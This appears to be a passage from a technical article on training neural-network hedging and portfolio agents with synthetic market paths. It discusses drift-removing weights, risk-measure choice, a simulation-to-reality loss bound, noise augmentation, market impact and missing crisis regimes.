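Suppose a stock rises by 10% on 60% of the paths and falls by 10% on the other 40%, for an average gain of 2%. Without trading costs, the weighting gives rising and falling paths 50% each, so the average gain becomes zero. If buying the stock costs 1%, the weighting stops at 55% rising and 45% falling, where the average gain of 1% equals the cost.

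The method works because the trader already holds the position that maximizes its utility, so buying slightly more or less would not help. The weights measure how much an extra unit of money is worth to the trader on each path. Under these weights, any small extra trade therefore earns zero on average if trading is free, and no more than its trading costs if it is not.

Buehler and colleagues also show that without this correction, the network learns a strategy that is the sum of a pure hedge and the profit-seeking trader's strategy. This result holds for the exponential utility behind the weights in step 3, without trading costs. In a market simulated by a GAN, the network trained on weighted paths had fewer extreme results than the ordinary network. When the researchers shifted the market slightly against the profit-seeking trades, the ordinary network's results became much worse, while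 the corrected network's barely changed. They chose shifts that would hurt the ordinary network, so the experiment demonstrates the danger but not how often it would arise.

The weighting removes real patterns along with false ones. Afterwards, no strategy makes a profit on average, so an agent meant to earn returns can do no better than not trading.

### Changing the objective instead

A bank can also discourage speculation through its choice of risk measure. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained networks to hedge an option in a GARCH market fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. They compared the networks with *delta hedging*, the standard method of holding shares in proportion to the option's sensitivity to the share price.

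When the network minimised its average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, its positions closely followed the standard hedge, with a rank correlation of 0.97. When it minimised the average over the worst half, the correlation was −0.27, and the network had largely stopped hedging. Its departures from the standard hedge earned an average of 1.37 on an option priced at 3.16. The worst half includes many ordinary outcomes, so this network could improve its score by taking positions with higher returns.

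François and colleagues suggest that removing the drift may not be enough to prevent speculation, because these departures were slightly too risky to meet the formal definition of a statistical arbitrage. The objection seems too strong, since Buehler and colleagues' weighting leaves no strategy with a positive average profit after costs, and that would include a strategy based on these departures.

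### Four sources of loss

Gelissen and Yuan, who compared simulated and historical training with their vine-copula simulator, also bound how much an agent can lose by training in the simulator instead of the real market:

$$V-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2K_T\,\zeta+2K_T\,C_d\,\varepsilon^{1/(2d-1)}+2E_{\text{sim}}+\eta_{\text{opt}}$$

Here *V* is the best value that any allowed policy can achieve in the real market, and *J* is the real-market value of the trained policy. *T* is the number of decisions and *d* the number of assets. The four terms have different causes:

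| Symbol | Source of loss | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| ζ | The model has the wrong form, or misdescribes the returns of individual assets | A better model, or more real data |
| ε | The fitted parameters that link the assets are wrong | More real data |
| E_sim | Average results on the simulated paths differ from the simulator's true averages | More simulated paths |
| η_opt | Training did not find the best policy for the simulated paths | Better training |

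The factor of 2 appears because the simulator can both overstate the value of the chosen policy and understate the value of the best one. The multiplier *K* grows with the number of decisions *T*, since early errors also affect later wealth and holdings. For logarithmic utility, *K* grows roughly as *T* to the power 1.5, so doubling the number of decisions makes it about 2.8 times as large.

The third term, *E*_sim, accounts for memorisation. It must cover the gap between simulated and expected results for every allowed policy, including one that has memorised the simulated paths. That gap can be very large when there are few paths. Adding paths can shrink it towards zero but does not reduce ζ or ε, which depend on how well the simulator matches the real market.

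The bound identifies the sources of loss but is far too loose to measure them. With seven assets, the exponent of ε is 1/13, so halving the second term requires parameter errors 8,192 times smaller. The constant *C* is at least 8⁷, or about 2.1 million. The theorem guarantees any resemblance between the simulated and real markets only if parameter errors are below about 10⁻⁷⁸. Gelissen and Yuan leave measuring the third and fourth terms to future work.

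### What a correct assumption can add

Synthetic paths can be useful without containing any new facts about the market. Similarly, training an image classifier on mirrored photographs of cats adds no new cats, but it builds in the correct assumption that the label doesn't depend on which way a cat faces. It also makes memorising the exact pixels of any one photograph less useful.

Ziyin, Minami and Imajo (2021), in *Theoretically Motivated Data Augmentation and Regularization for Portfolio Construction*, apply this idea to a network that divides money between cash and one stock whose price follows geometric Brownian motion. Each training day has only one recorded return, so a flexible network treats that return as certain and takes the largest position it can in that direction.

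Their remedy adds fresh random noise to the recorded prices during training. The noise is proportional to the price and stronger on days with larger returns. A big gain then looks uncertain, and the penalty for risk stops the network from betting heavily on it. They prove that the right amount of this noise gives better results than no noise or constant-strength noise.

Suppose the stock gains 0.03% a day on average with a standard deviation of 1%, and the investor has a risk aversion of 3. By their formulas, the network trained without noise is worth −3.6% a year to the investor, the one trained with noise 1.9%, and the best possible policy 3.8%. The network trained with noise achieves about half of the possible benefit because the noise leads it to hold the ideal amount on days with a recorded gain and nothing on the others.

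This theorem concerns the network's performance on new returns drawn for the training days, not on returns from later days. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the method is also optimal on later prices for portfolios that never change. However, the ideal noise depends on the stock's true volatility and average return, and the average return remains very uncertain even with ten years of data. In a test on only one stock, Microsoft, their noise improved the Sharpe ratio while weight decay did not.

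Outside knowledge can also improve the simulator in which stocks earned 9% more than cash. Suppose a researcher has good independent reasons to expect about 4%, give or take 2 points. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives 4.7%. Using this figure in the simulator lowers the agent's best share in stocks from 117% to 61%, much closer to the correct 52%. The improvement comes from the researcher's knowledge, and a mistaken belief could have made the result worse. Synthetic paths are a practical way to build such knowledge into a neural network.

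Cetingoz and Lehalle accept a version of this argument. They note that adding noise has long been known to make optimisation more robust, so a generator that only adds well-chosen noise to the historical data would still have some use.

### The agent's own orders and missing regimes

Gelissen and Yuan's bound assumes that the agent's trades do not affect returns. Their model can include a cost for each trade but, like historical replay, it leaves out market impact, so the simulated prices stay the same however much the agent buys.

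By a common rule of thumb, an order moves the price by roughly the daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. With a daily volatility of 1%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.1%, and an order for 10% moves it by about 0.3%. A signal that earns 0.2% per trade before price impact can therefore make money for a small investor and lose money for a large one. On price paths that do not respond to the agent's orders, the signal earns 0.2% at any order size, so an agent can learn to trade as much as its limits allow.

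The historical record does not show how the market would have responded to orders that the agent never placed, so the researcher has to assume a response. Adding more synthetic paths cannot supply this missing information. Zhu and Cai add that even a simulation with realistic costs can overstate profits if it ignores other investors who adopt the same signal.

The record may also lack whole regimes. If a certain kind of crisis did not occur in ten years of data, its probability could still be as high as 26% a year, because at that rate about one decade in twenty would pass without one. A resampled path cannot contain such a crisis, and a fitted generator has no examples of how prices would behave in it. Older prices may include one, but may be less relevant to today's market.

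Adversarial training does not fill this gap, because its generator can only extrapolate. A researcher can instead write crisis scenarios by hand, such as one in which stocks and bonds fall together for two years. An agent trained on these scenarios can learn to limit its losses in them, but historical prices cannot show how likely the scenarios are or how much return the agent should give up to prepare for them.
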